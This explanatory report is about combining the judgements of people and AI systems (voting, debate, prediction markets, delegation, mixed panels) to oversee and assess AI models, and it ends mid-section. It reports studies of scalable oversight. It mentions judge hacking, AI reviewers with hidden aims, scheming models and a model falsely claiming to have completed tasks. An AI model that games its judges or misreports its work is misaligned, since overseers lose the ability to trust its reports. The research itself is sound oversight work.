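# Pooling the judgements of people and AI systems through voting, debate, markets and deliberation

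## What problem arises when people and AI systems disagree and nobody can check the answer?

Judgement pooling means combining the opinions of several people or machines into one verdict, as juries, medical boards and betting markets do. AI systems now produce work that the people responsible for them cannot fully check. AI safety researchers, who study how to prevent harm from AI, therefore ask whether a group of imperfect human and AI judges can reach verdicts sound enough to use in training, reviewing or approving systems more capable than their overseers.

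In an invented case, a company has trained a new AI model and must decide whether to deploy it, both to customers and inside the company. An AI system has run the safety tests and written a report concluding that the model is safe to deploy. Three AI reviewers and two human experts read the report. Two of the AI reviewers and one of the experts accept its conclusion, and the other two reject it. A majority vote would approve deployment, but none of the five can check whether the conclusion is correct. The company wants to know how the model will behave once it has the power to do real damage, and it cannot safely give the model that power to find out.

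Something close to this already happens. For the August 2026 edition of its periodic risk report, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, asked one of them, Claude Mythos 5, to review the section on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues goals its makers would reject. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the model had access to internal messages and code and took 24 minutes. It first declared a conflict of interest, because it was a Claude model reviewing an assessment of Claude models. It found the draft largely faithful but criticised one part as more reassuring than the full record supported. By the model's account, senior staff also disagreed over the decision to raise the risk rating from "very low" to "low".

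### Four sources of disagreement

Reviewers may disagree because they have different information. The human expert who rejects the report may have seen the log of a failed test that the others never received. In the August review, Claude had read about an incident that Anthropic redacted from the public version, so outside readers had less information than Claude did.

They may also read the same pages and reason badly about them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found a small error of this kind when it reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 report. Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative one when summarising a staff survey.

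Different aims are harder to detect. A human expert may hold shares in the company. An AI reviewer may have learned in training that approval pleases its users or, in the worst case, may want the new model deployed for its own reasons. Such reviewers can then report something other than what they believe. Economists call this the principal-agent problem, in which one party (the principal) delegates work to another (the agent) that has its own interests and often knows more. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) applies that framework to AI and argues that one should ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what must be given up to achieve it.

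The words "for whom" and "at what cost" bring in values. Suppose all five reviewers agree that the model has a one in a thousand chance of causing serious harm, but one thinks the benefits justify that risk and another does not. More evidence about the model will not resolve their disagreement, because they already agree about the model. Differences in information, reasoning and aims can also hide or distort the truth, but there is a fact about how the model would behave, and better evidence, better reasoning or more honest reporting would bring the reviewers closer to it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, openly makes this assumption for part of its work. Its research agenda *Cognitive Science* supposes that an AI system's output has a quality that is knowable in theory, even if nobody can discern it at the time.

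The phrase "safe to deploy" combines a question of fact, how likely serious harm is, with a question of value, whether that likelihood is acceptable. Anthropic's August rating partly mixed the two. The Next Web reports that the company thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but moved to "low" to reflect its uncertainty. Two people could accept all the evidence in the document and still disagree about how much doubt warrants a higher rating.

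Even when a question has a true answer, agreement among reviewers is weak evidence that they have found it. Reviewers can accept a conclusion while doubting the evidence offered for it, and a bare "yes" would hide that doubt. METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic's February conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development was very low, but judged the evidence in the report inadequate to establish it. METR found that the staff survey had too few respondents and that its answer options were too coarse. It based its agreement on other grounds, including its own evaluations of the model. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) took a similar view of the August edition's claim that the models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly. He thought the claim was probably true for now but doubted the value of the evidence offered.

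Reviewers can also agree and still be wrong. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of another Claude model's safety document, raises the concern that most of the AI evaluators came from the same model family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. Whole fields of human experts can be wrong too. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of nineteenth-century physicists, who widely accepted that light travels through an invisible medium called the aether.

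### Six families of arrangement

The simplest way to turn the five opinions into one is a vote. Each reviewer gives a verdict, and an aggregation rule, which is a procedure settled in advance, combines the verdicts into a decision. Majority rule clears the model, but a rule that gives more weight to reviewers with good records, or to those who are most confident, might block it.

In a group discussion, the reviewers show each other their answers and reasons, then revise their answers. The expert who saw the failed test can tell the others about it. Many computer science papers call this kind of discussion "multi-agent debate", although it has no outside judge and no winner.

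Debate in the stricter sense is a contest. One AI system argues that the new model is safe, another argues that it is not, and a separate judge, who usually knows less than either, picks the winner. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018 as a way to train AI systems. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) identifies the underlying assumption that arguing for the truth is easier than arguing for a falsehood. If so, the two sides expose each other's errors and leave the judge less to work out alone.

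A mediator, human or AI, looks for common ground instead of a winner. It might draft a statement that all five reviewers could sign. Or it might look for the crux, the specific point causing the disagreement. For example, the five might differ only over whether one test was realistic.

In a prediction market, the reviewers would trade a contract that pays out if, say, the model causes a serious incident within a year. Anyone who thinks the price is too low can expect to profit by buying, so the price moves towards what the traders collectively know. An observer can then read the price as a probability. The market works only if someone eventually establishes whether the incident happened.

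For questions that are never resolved, economists have devised payment schemes that score each reviewer's answer against those of other reviewers. The schemes are meant to let reviewers earn the most by answering honestly, at least when the others are honest too.

### Where the verdict goes

Many of these arrangements are forms of what researchers call scalable oversight, in which a weaker overseer supervises AI systems whose work it cannot fully check. AISI gives the example of a model that writes code for people who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run. Researchers hope to reduce a hard question to easier ones that people can judge reliably.

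A verdict may serve as a training signal. Developers have people compare or rate a model's outputs, then adjust the model to produce more of what the raters liked. The Next Web reports that roughly 50,000 people generated some 133 million exchanges on Anthropic's human-feedback platforms in eleven months. If a judge regularly makes the same mistake, the model can learn to exploit it to win approval, which researchers call judge hacking.

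A verdict can also decide whether an AI system may take a particular action. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) distinguishes a training method, which should make honesty the model's best policy, from a check during use, which should catch the model when it lies or does harm. AISI describes such checks as automated filters that flag suspicious behaviour, with a person confirming any costly response. Nearly everything the person sees is harmless, so it is hard to stay alert for the rare exception.

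The invented case is an example of a third use, as evidence for a deployment decision. Here there may be only one verdict, based on a large body of tests, and the company may be unable to reverse it after releasing the model.

### How researchers test an arrangement

To test an arrangement, experimenters need questions whose correct answer, the ground truth, they know and the judge does not. They run the arrangement and record how often the judge is right. They must also imitate the gap between a human overseer and a more capable AI system. One method, information asymmetry, is to let the debaters read a source text, such as a long story, that the judge cannot read. Another is to pair strong AI debaters with a weaker AI judge. Sudhir and colleagues added a third, which is to give a calculator to the debaters but not to the judge.

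Experimenters need a baseline to compare debate against. One baseline is the judge answering without help. But when the debaters can read a text that the judge cannot, almost any arrangement will beat an unaided judge, because some of the text gets through. Experimenters have therefore also compared debate with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for one answer and nobody opposes it. In the usual version, the consultant is assigned the right or the wrong answer at random.

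Sudhir and colleagues think beating consultancy is still too low a bar, because it shows only that hearing both sides is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time. They also object to judge accuracy as a measure. On a sample of school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time. A judge who believed whatever it argued would therefore score very well without providing any supervision.

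Their own measure asks how much an AI system gains by arguing for the truth:

agent score difference = log *p*(true) − log *p*(false)

Here *p*(true) is the probability that the judge gives to the true answer after an AI system has argued for it, and *p*(false) is the same for the false answer. The two come from separate runs and need not add up to one. If *p*(true) is 0.8 and *p*(false) is 0.6, the difference between their natural logarithms is about 0.29. If both are 0.9, the difference is zero, and the system has no incentive to argue for the true answer. In a trial with 100 questions and a single judge model, consultancy did worse on this measure than the judge alone. The trial was small, but it suggests that an arrangement could beat consultancy and still be worse than no help.

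Nearly all such experiments have two limits. First, the experimenters have usually told the "dishonest" AI system to argue for a wrong answer, and it may lie differently from a system with its own motives. Second, an arrangement that works on questions with an answer key may fail on questions without one. To reduce this second problem, Bowkis and colleagues suggest having non-experts judge questions that experts can settle, or using finished research projects whose results appeared after the AI system's training data ended.

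### The case for urgency

Two papers from AISI explain why the institute considers this problem urgent. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, observes that people already delegate consequential tasks to AI agents without the social norms and institutions that make it reasonably safe to delegate to other people. Making these systems behave well requires human judgement at every stage, from choosing the training data to the final audit, and the paper identifies five bottlenecks in that judgement.

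One bottleneck is that judgement is biased and depends on context. In a workshop proposal, *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues list some known distortions: an irrelevant extra option can change which of two answers a person prefers, and a number seen earlier can pull an estimate towards it. Another is that people's values differ and are contested.

A third obstacle to checking is that people have limited attention and can read only so much. When Anthropic discovered that its filters against biological-weapons content had been off on its feedback platforms for those eleven months, its staff could not have read the 133 million exchanges. Claude Sonnet 5 went through every human message and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Most came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate testing. Staff read the 62 that did not, plus 30 randomly chosen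 test transcripts.

The remaining two are limited counterfactual reasoning and expertise-limited verification. The human experts in the invented case would face both, because they must imagine what the model would have done if a test had been real, and they may not understand every method in the report.

Some developers and researchers hope to have AI agents do more and more of the research on making later AI systems safe. This research would end in an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next model is not scheming, meaning not covertly pursuing a hidden objective. The estimate should be calibrated, so that claims given an 80% probability turn out to be true 80% of the time. Bowkis and colleagues argue that even if the agents are honest and do not sabotage the work, they could still produce a convincing assessment that is badly wrong.

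Errors can arise within individual studies. Much safety research consists of "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which lack clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One example is deciding what an honesty test implies about a model's behaviour after release. An agent trained on human approval will get better at whatever people approve of, so the remaining errors will tend to be those that reviewers miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no human colleague would, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model that it is being tested.

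The other route does not require a faulty study. Suppose agents produce ten papers, each sound within its stated uncertainty and each giving evidence that the next model is not scheming. If we treat the papers as independent, together they are strongly reassuring. But all ten may depend on the same theory of how AI models behave, and if that theory is false, all ten fail. If, for illustration, each paper had a one in five chance of clearing a scheming model, and those chances were independent, all ten would clear it about once in ten million cases. If the whole risk lay in the shared theory, all ten would clear it once in five. Reviewers who checked each paper separately would find nothing wrong. This problem, called correlated errors, affects panels of judges as much as collections of papers.

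Other sciences recover from mistakes because later experiments expose them, as they did with the aether. But an overconfident safety assessment could lead a company to deploy a dangerous AI model before anyone notices the error.

The paper argues that assessments can fail in this way but doesn't measure how often they do. People did catch the failures it cites from current models, such as GPT-5.5 falsely claiming to have finished impossible coding tasks in 29% of samples. Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, is more hopeful about part of the work. He argues that other sciences will have to solve similar problems of evaluation, with commercial pressure behind them, and that experimental safety research should benefit. He is less confident about research that resembles philosophy or futurism, where the human record looks worse. The disagreement is narrower than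 it first appears, because the last step of a safety assessment, deciding what all the experiments show as a whole, is much like that philosophical research.

Bowkis and colleagues say that existing methods of scalable oversight do not yet handle that step. Most of these methods break a hard question into smaller ones and assume that a single person can answer each clearly and correctly. In a safety assessment, experts will still disagree about some of the smaller questions, such as how much weight one experiment deserves.

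## When are many judges more reliable than one?

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the classic argument for majority voting in 1785. He considered a question with two possible answers, one of them right, and assumed that every judge votes honestly and has the same probability *p*, greater than one half, of picking the right answer. He also assumed that the judges err independently, so learning that one is wrong gives no clue about whether another is. Condorcet's jury theorem is that, under these assumptions, a majority is more likely to be right than any single judge, and its accuracy rises towards 100% as the panel grows.

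Suppose each of the five reviewers in the invented case is right 70% of the time. The majority is right when at least three of them are. There are ten ways to choose which three are right, so exactly three are right with probability 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 0.309. Exactly four are right with probability 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 = 0.360, and all five are right with probability 0.7⁵ = 0.168. These add up to 0.837, so the majority is right about 84% of the time. With nine such reviewers, the majority would be right about 90% of the time.

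The same arithmetic works in reverse. If each reviewer is right only 40% of the time, a majority of five is right about 32% of the time, and a very large panel is almost certain to be wrong. This can happen even to good judges on questions that mislead most people. It is a real danger in safety assessments, where the errors that remain tend to be the ones that reviewers miss. On those errors, *p* may well be below one half. (Asking people to predict each other's answers can sometimes reveal that a minority knows better.)

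Judges in a large panel can differ in skill, as long as their average accuracy stays clearly above one half. A lack of independence is a much bigger problem than unequal skill.

### What shared errors cost

To see why, score each judge 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and call the variance of that score *v*. Let *r* be the correlation between any two judges' scores. The sum of *n* scores contains *n* variances of size *v* and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances of size *rv*. Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the panel's average error:

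*v*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*

A panel of *m* independent judges would have variance *v*/*m*. Setting the two equal and solving for *m* gives the number of independent judges that would be equally noisy:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

The effective number of judges falls from *n* when there is no correlation to one when correlation is perfect. Nine judges at *r* = 0.7 count as 9/6.6, or about 1.4, and five judges at *r* = 0.95 count as 5/4.8, or about one. Adding judges soon stops helping, because the effective number can never exceed 1/*r*. At *r* = 0.7, even a thousand judges count as fewer than one and a half.

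Two panels with the same effective number can differ in how often the majority is right, because the formula describes only how noisy the panel's average is. For example, five reviewers might each be right 70% of the time, with three always voting alike and the other two erring independently. Three of the ten pairs then have a correlation of 1 and the rest have a correlation of 0, so the average correlation is 0.3 and the effective number is about 2.3. The three who vote alike always form a majority, so the panel is right 70% of the time, the same as one reviewer. If all five instead voted as one on a random 30% of questions and independently on the others, the average correlation and the effective number would be the same, but the majority would be right about 80% of the time.

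### How alike AI judges are

Researchers have measured correlated errors in AI models many times. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, two models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both were wrong. Random guessing among the three wrong options would give 33%. Errors were more similar between models from the same company or with the same architecture. They were also more similar between more accurate models, even after controlling for those shared features.

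Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found, among 130 models, that more capable models make more similar mistakes. They compared each model with models of similar ability from other developers, using a measure that subtracts the agreement two models would reach through accuracy alone. They also had nine models judge other models' free-text answers without an answer key, so a judge that held the same false belief as the model it was judging would mark the wrong answer as correct. The judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes like their own, even after controlling for the judged models' actual accuracy.

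*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) shows how little a panel can gain from voting when its members make the same mistakes. Nine models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The answer key was the majority label of 100 human annotators. If the models had kept their individual error patterns but erred independently, their majority would have been right about 94% of the time. The actual majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such question. When the models were unanimous, they were wrong 9% of the time.

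Errors could coincide because some questions are hard for everyone. To check this, Kohli sorted the questions by how much the human annotators had disagreed about them. Difficulty measured this way explained only 7% of the shortfall, or 13.5% with finer sorting. Asking the models to reason step by step slightly raised the average correlation, from 0.39 to 0.46. One reservation is that where annotators disagree, their majority label may record the more common reading instead of a correct answer.

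In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) ran 32 models on questions of the same type and found that they counted as about two effective votes. Their formulas explain this by splitting the variance of a panel's average into a part that all the judges share and a part private to each. Adding judges shrinks only the private part.

Sampling one model repeatedly is worse still. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) built juries this way and had them pick the better of two responses. On a deliberately tricky test set, error correlations were 0.944 to 0.972 for the Qwen3 models and 0.664 to 0.706 for the MiniMax models. The smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time alone, 47.5% as a jury of three and 48.2% as a jury of five. Since it was right less than half the time, independent errors would have made the larger juries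 worse, but the extra votes made little difference. Yang and colleagues also tested juries of models from different families, which fell short of what independent errors would predict.

Using better models from rival companies does not restore independence. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of responses. Each model was right 91–93% of the time, but their average error correlation was 0.56, compared with 0.21 for a panel of small open models on a larger sample from the same benchmark. If the three AI reviewers in the invented case resembled these three models, their votes would count as about 1.4 independent votes.

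| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models, two prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Seven model families (Kohli) | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Three frontier models from rival companies (Hossain and colleagues) | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| One MiniMax model, sampled five times (Yang and colleagues) | 5 | 0.66–0.71 | 1.3–1.4 |
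| One Qwen3 model, sampled five times (Yang and colleagues) | 5 | 0.94–0.97 | 1.0 |

Some of the correlation among very accurate judges may come from wrong reference answers, because good judges will all be marked wrong on those questions. When Hossain and colleagues randomly flipped up to 10% of the reference answers, the correlation in their panel of small models barely changed. But a few wrong reference answers matter much more for judges who are wrong on only 8% of questions than for judges who are wrong on a third of them.

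Ignoring the correlation can also change a conclusion. The same researchers compared two sets of responses, first counting every judge's vote as separate evidence and then counting each question only once. In as many as 28% of the comparisons, only the first method found a statistically significant difference. A developer who counted ten AI votes on each of 100 questions as 1,000 observations could therefore report an improvement that the evidence does not support.

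### Can a panel beat its best member?

Judges that work in different ways can still make the same mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested judges that grade work against a list of criteria. One was Jev, a model that returns only probabilities over permitted answers, with no written reasoning. The others were ordinary language models that reason before they answer. The researchers checked the verdicts of three language models on 84 of Jev's most confident mistakes. Of those 252 verdicts, 96.0% repeated Jev's wrong answer, compared with about 50.3% expected if the errors were independent. No jury that took the median verdict was significantly more accurate than the best single judge.

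Human raters disagreed on most of those 84 items, so some of the apparent mistakes may be defensible readings. The raters may also have followed conventions that weren't in the written criteria. Still, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels on all seven sets of graded criteria.

In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) found that the majority vote of five AI judges matched a human ranking less closely than either of the two best judges did alone. The judges, which came from three companies, chose winners in 4,000 contests from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous AI answers and vote for the better one. The researchers then compared the resulting rankings of nine AI systems with the ranking from human votes. On a scale where 1 means identical order, the majority scored 0.78, the two best judges each scored 0.89, and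 the worst scored 0.17. Han and Kim fixed their hypotheses before collecting these results.

In contests where three cheaper judges all chose a winner, all three disagreed with the human voter 15.8% of the time, compared with the 3.5% expected if their disagreements were independent. But each contest had only one human vote, and if that voter had unusual taste, every competent judge would disagree with them. Han and Kim found some support for this explanation. When they pooled the votes for each pair of systems to average out individual quirks, the three judges shared only one wrong conclusion in 23.

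Picking the best judge requires some questions whose answers are known. Without them, someone choosing among the five judges might have picked the one that scored 0.17. Taking the panel's majority vote avoids that risk, so the panel is useful even when it improves little on a good judge.

### Weighting votes and handing them over

Giving every judge an equal vote wastes information if some judges are better than others. Suppose that one of the five reviewers is right 90% of the time and the other four 60%, all independently. A simple majority is right 79% of the time, less often than the best reviewer alone.

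Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush showed in 1982 that the best rule for independent judges gives each vote the weight log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the judge's probability of being right. Each vote multiplies the odds in favour of an answer by *p*/(1 − *p*), so the logarithms can be added. The strong reviewer gets a weight of 2.20 and each of the other four gets 0.41. Those four weights add up to 1.62, so the strong reviewer always decides, and the panel's accuracy rises to 90%. A judge who is right half the time gets no weight, and one who is right less often gets a negative weight, so their vote counts for the opposite answer.

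Real AI panels have gained much less from weighting. In Kohli's main test, weighting votes by each judge's measured accuracy raised the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 72.2%. The judges had similar skill, and weighting could not remove mistakes the judges shared. A classic method that estimates each judge's skill from patterns of agreement, without an answer key, lowered accuracy to 70.7%. This method can overrate a judge that makes the same mistakes as the others.

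The panel can also weight each vote by the judge's confidence. If the judges are independent and calibrated, the same formula applies, with each judge's stated probability in place of *p*. Rao and Callison-Burch found that Jev's confidence helped separate its right answers from its wrong ones on most sets of criteria. But on all the sets of graded criteria, the other judges repeated Jev's mistakes most often when Jev was most confident. A panel weighted by confidence would therefore give the most weight to some of the errors its members were most likely to share.

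A judge can also pass the question to someone better. In liquid democracy, voters can cast their own votes or give them to someone they trust, who can pass them on again. In *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, Sakai, Song and Larson (2026) applied this to repeated answers from one small model. They sampled 128 answers to each of about 12,000 exam questions and split each set into 16 groups of eight, with each group acting as one voter. A group kept more of its vote for its own answer when its eight answers agreed more. It passed the rest to groups with similar written reasoning, which divided what they received in the same way until every share had gone to an answer.

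Delegation was right on 42.2% of the questions, against 40.7% for a simple majority. A perfect selector, which chose the right answer whenever any group had it, would have reached 44.7%, so delegation gained 1.5 of the 4 percentage points available. The gain came entirely from letting uncertain groups give away more of their vote. Adding estimates of which groups deserved the votes did not help. The test used only one small model, so it is still unknown whether the method works for a panel of different models.

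Too much delegation removes the advantage of having many judges. If nine independent judges are each right 70% of the time, their majority verdict is right 90% of the time. If the ninth were instead right 80% of the time, each of the other eight could sensibly delegate their vote to that judge, but the group's verdict would then be right only 80% of the time.

Delegation, too, improves accuracy only if the second judge is right on some questions the first gets wrong. Rao and Callison-Burch simulated a system in which Jev answered when confident and passed other questions to one of its maker's fast, lower-priced language models. Even with the confidence threshold chosen in hindsight, the system beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points. It often saved money, because the language model cost at least 16 times as much as Jev.

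### Does diversity beat ability?

If shared errors are the problem, a panel of varied members might do better than a panel of the best ones. Lu Hong and Scott Page made the best-known case for this in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). In their simulation, agents search for the highest of 2,000 random numbers arranged in a circle. Each agent has three step lengths, such as 2, 5 and 11. It looks ahead by each distance, moves if it finds a higher number, and stops when no step leads to one. In a team, the next agent takes over from that spot. A team of ten randomly chosen agents did better on average than a team of the ten best solo searchers, because the best searchers tended to use similar steps and so got stuck in the same places.

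Hong and Page also proved a theorem, which the mathematician Abigail Thompson criticised in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014). The theorem assumes that wherever one agent gets stuck short of the best answer, some other agent can make progress, so a large enough random team will always find the best answer. It also assumes a single best type of agent and a pool so large that it contains many copies of that type. The "high-ability" team therefore consists of identical agents that all get stuck in the same place. Thompson argued that the result follows almost immediately from these assumptions and doesn't support a general claim about diversity. She also attributed the simulation's result to randomness. The philosopher Daniel Singer replied in 2019 that diversity did explain the simulation's result, but his defence does not show that the theorem supports the general claim.

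A more basic difficulty is that safety reviewers have no sure test of whether one answer is better than another. Hong and Page's agents can always tell whether a new position is higher than the old one, so a single agent with a better idea moves the whole team forward. If one of the five reviewers has the right answer and the others cannot recognise it, that answer will lose the vote.

Replacing some of an AI panel's most accurate judges with less accurate ones can slightly improve the panel's accuracy. Li and colleagues began with panels of the most accurate judges and replaced at most two members. The judges they removed had ranked between first and sixth in accuracy, and the replacements between fifteenth and thirty-second. The panels' accuracy still rose by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points, because the judges they removed had mostly duplicated each other's judgements. The researchers needed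 questions with known answers to find the right swaps.

Results from Hossain and colleagues suggest that diversity helps a panel when it doesn't much lower the average accuracy of its judges. On a general benchmark, the majority vote of the three frontier judges from rival companies was right 93.3% of the time. A mixed panel of six frontier and five small models reached 91.5%, although its effective number was much higher. On a set of safety judgements, the mixed panel did better, with 71.3% against 68.0% for the three frontier judges. The small models were far less accurate than the frontier models on the general benchmark, but only somewhat less accurate on the safety judgements.

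### When majorities contradict each other

So far each panel has voted on one question at a time, but a safety review usually involves several connected questions. Majority voting on these can produce contradictory answers even when every judge reasons perfectly.

Suppose three reviewers agree to declare the new model safe if, and only if, the tests were valid and the model passed them. They vote as follows:

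| | The tests were valid | The tests were passed | The model is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewer B | Yes | No | No |
| Reviewer C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each reviewer is consistent, but the panel as a whole accepts both reasons for calling the model safe and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Legal scholars first noticed this pattern in courts with several judges, and philosophers now call it the discursive dilemma.

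Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002) that the problem is not limited to majority rule. When a panel judges two claims and their conjunction, as in the three columns above, no aggregation rule can meet all four of these conditions: it works for every combination of consistent individual views; it counts all judges equally; it treats every claim alike, so that the same pattern of votes always produces the same verdict; and its verdicts are always complete and logically consistent. A panel therefore has to give up at least one condition.

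Some panels can drop the requirement to handle every combination of views. List later proved that majority verdicts stay consistent if the judges can be arranged in a single line so that, on each claim, those who accept it are all on one side and those who reject it are all on the other. Reviewers who differ only in how cautious they are might fit this pattern, but there is no guarantee that they will.

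A panel can instead leave some questions open. If it accepts a claim only when more than two thirds of the judges do, it can never accept "valid", "passed" and "not safe" together, because each consistent judge accepts at most two of the three. In the example, however, the judges split two to one on every claim, so the panel would reach no verdict on any of them. Letting one judge decide also removes the contradiction, but it gives up equality and the benefit of having a panel.

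The remaining option is to treat some claims differently from others. Under a premise-based rule, the panel votes on the two reasons and deduces the conclusion from the results, so in the example it clears the model. It rejects the model under a conclusion-based rule, where it votes only on whether the model is safe.

Suppose each of the three reviewers is right 70% of the time about each reason, independently. If the tests were valid and the model passed them, the reviewers would clear it 61% of the time under the premise-based rule and 49% under the conclusion-based rule. If the model passed but the tests were invalid, they would wrongly clear it 17% of the time under the premise-based rule and 11% under the conclusion-based rule. A company that fears a wrong approval more than a delay might therefore prefer to vote on the conclusion. But in the case in the table, two of the three reviewers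 would reject the model without a majority agreeing on why, so the company couldn't give its developers an agreed reason or tell them what to fix.

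## Do people and AI systems judge better together than apart?

AI judges tend to make the same mistakes, so a panel short of independent votes might gain more from adding people than from adding models. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) distinguishes two tests of whether such a combination works. The easier test, human augmentation, is whether a person with AI help does better than a person alone. The harder test, synergy, is whether the combination does better than both the person alone and the AI alone.

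In one experiment, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% of the time when they saw an AI's predictions. The AI alone was right 73% of the time, so its predictions helped people a great deal, but people would have done better still by simply accepting them. Out of 100 reviews, for example, people might have corrected 8 of the AI's 27 mistakes and overturned 12 of its 73 right answers, a net loss of four.

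When the same set-up was used to identify birds in pictures, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%.

The harder test assumes that someone would be willing to leave the decision to the AI. If a company doubts a model's aims, it may want a person involved even if that makes decisions somewhat less accurate on average. But the person is useful only if they catch the model's errors.

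### The record up to 2023

Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured each difference as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. On average, people and AI systems working together scored 0.64 higher than people alone, a medium to large effect, but 0.23 lower than whichever of the two was better alone.

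The losses came from decision tasks, where people chose among fixed options and the average effect was −0.27. When people created something, such as a text or an image, the average effect was +0.19, but there were only 34 such results, too few to rule out chance. The difference between the two averages was nonetheless statistically significant.

When people were better at the task than the AI, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference.

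These experiments predate most current models. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Confirmation Bias* that the average loss disappears if one counts only the studies from 2022 and 2023. The baseline is also slightly too high, because choosing the better of two measured scores favours whichever side scored well by luck. But if the pattern still holds, synergy should become rarer as models overtake people at more tasks.

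### Mixed panels of physicians and AI models

A panel can combine answers from people and AI systems without anyone having to decide whether to trust the AI. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, collected answers from physicians and AI models separately and combined them with a fixed rule. They used 2,133 written medical cases from an online platform, 40,762 sets of diagnoses from physicians, and five models that are now old, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus.

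Physicians gave one diagnosis or a ranked list, and each model ranked its five most likely. Software matched different names for the same disease. Each diagnosis then earned points from everyone who listed it:

score = sum of (weight of the source / rank the source gave it)

The researchers set the weights based on accuracy on one fifth of the cases and tested the panels on the rest. Each model had its own weight, but all physicians shared one because many of them had diagnosed only a few cases.

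Suppose a physician with weight 1.0 lists a lung clot first. One model, with weight 1.2, lists pneumonia first and a lung clot second. Another, with weight 1.1, lists heart failure first and a lung clot third. Dividing each weight by the diagnosis's rank gives the clot a score of 1.0 + 0.6 + 0.37 = 1.97, against 1.2 for pneumonia and 1.1 for heart failure. The panel therefore picks the clot, even though both models ranked other diagnoses first.

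Four of the five models were more accurate than the average physician, but each of the five did better when combined with a single physician. The panel of all five models outperformed 85% of physicians on its own, and adding physicians improved it further. Adding one of the two best models to a group of physicians helped more than adding another physician. Even the weakest model, which was less accurate than the average physician, usually helped a little.

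The gains came from people and models making different errors. Individual models left the correct diagnosis off their lists in 34% to 54% of cases. In those cases, an individual physician listed it 30% to 38% of the time, and a group of five physicians did so 55% to 65% of the time. Physicians listed it in about 51% of all cases, so the cases the models missed were harder for people too. When a physician and a model were both wrong, they also named the same wrong disease less often than two models did.

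This method suits medicine because there are tens of thousands of possible diagnoses, so wrong answers are spread across many of them while right answers all match. A vote on whether an AI model is safe to deploy has only one wrong answer, so every mistaken vote goes to it.

The physicians in these simulated panels never worked with the models or saw their answers. The platform's editors may have left out very common and very rare cases. Zöller and colleagues think the gain in real clinics would probably be smaller. The best model gained the least from adding people, which suggests that newer models would gain even less.

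The panels may have worked partly because they kept people's answers separate from the AI's. People who follow the same advice are likely to share its mistakes, and *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) cites evidence that AI advice can make individuals more accurate but the crowd less accurate.

### Answering what one knows and deferring on the rest

In 2022 Samuel Bowman and colleagues reported that people who chatted with an AI model answered difficult questions better than people or the model did alone. Participants described cross-examining the model and asking it for specific information. The result looked encouraging for scalable oversight.

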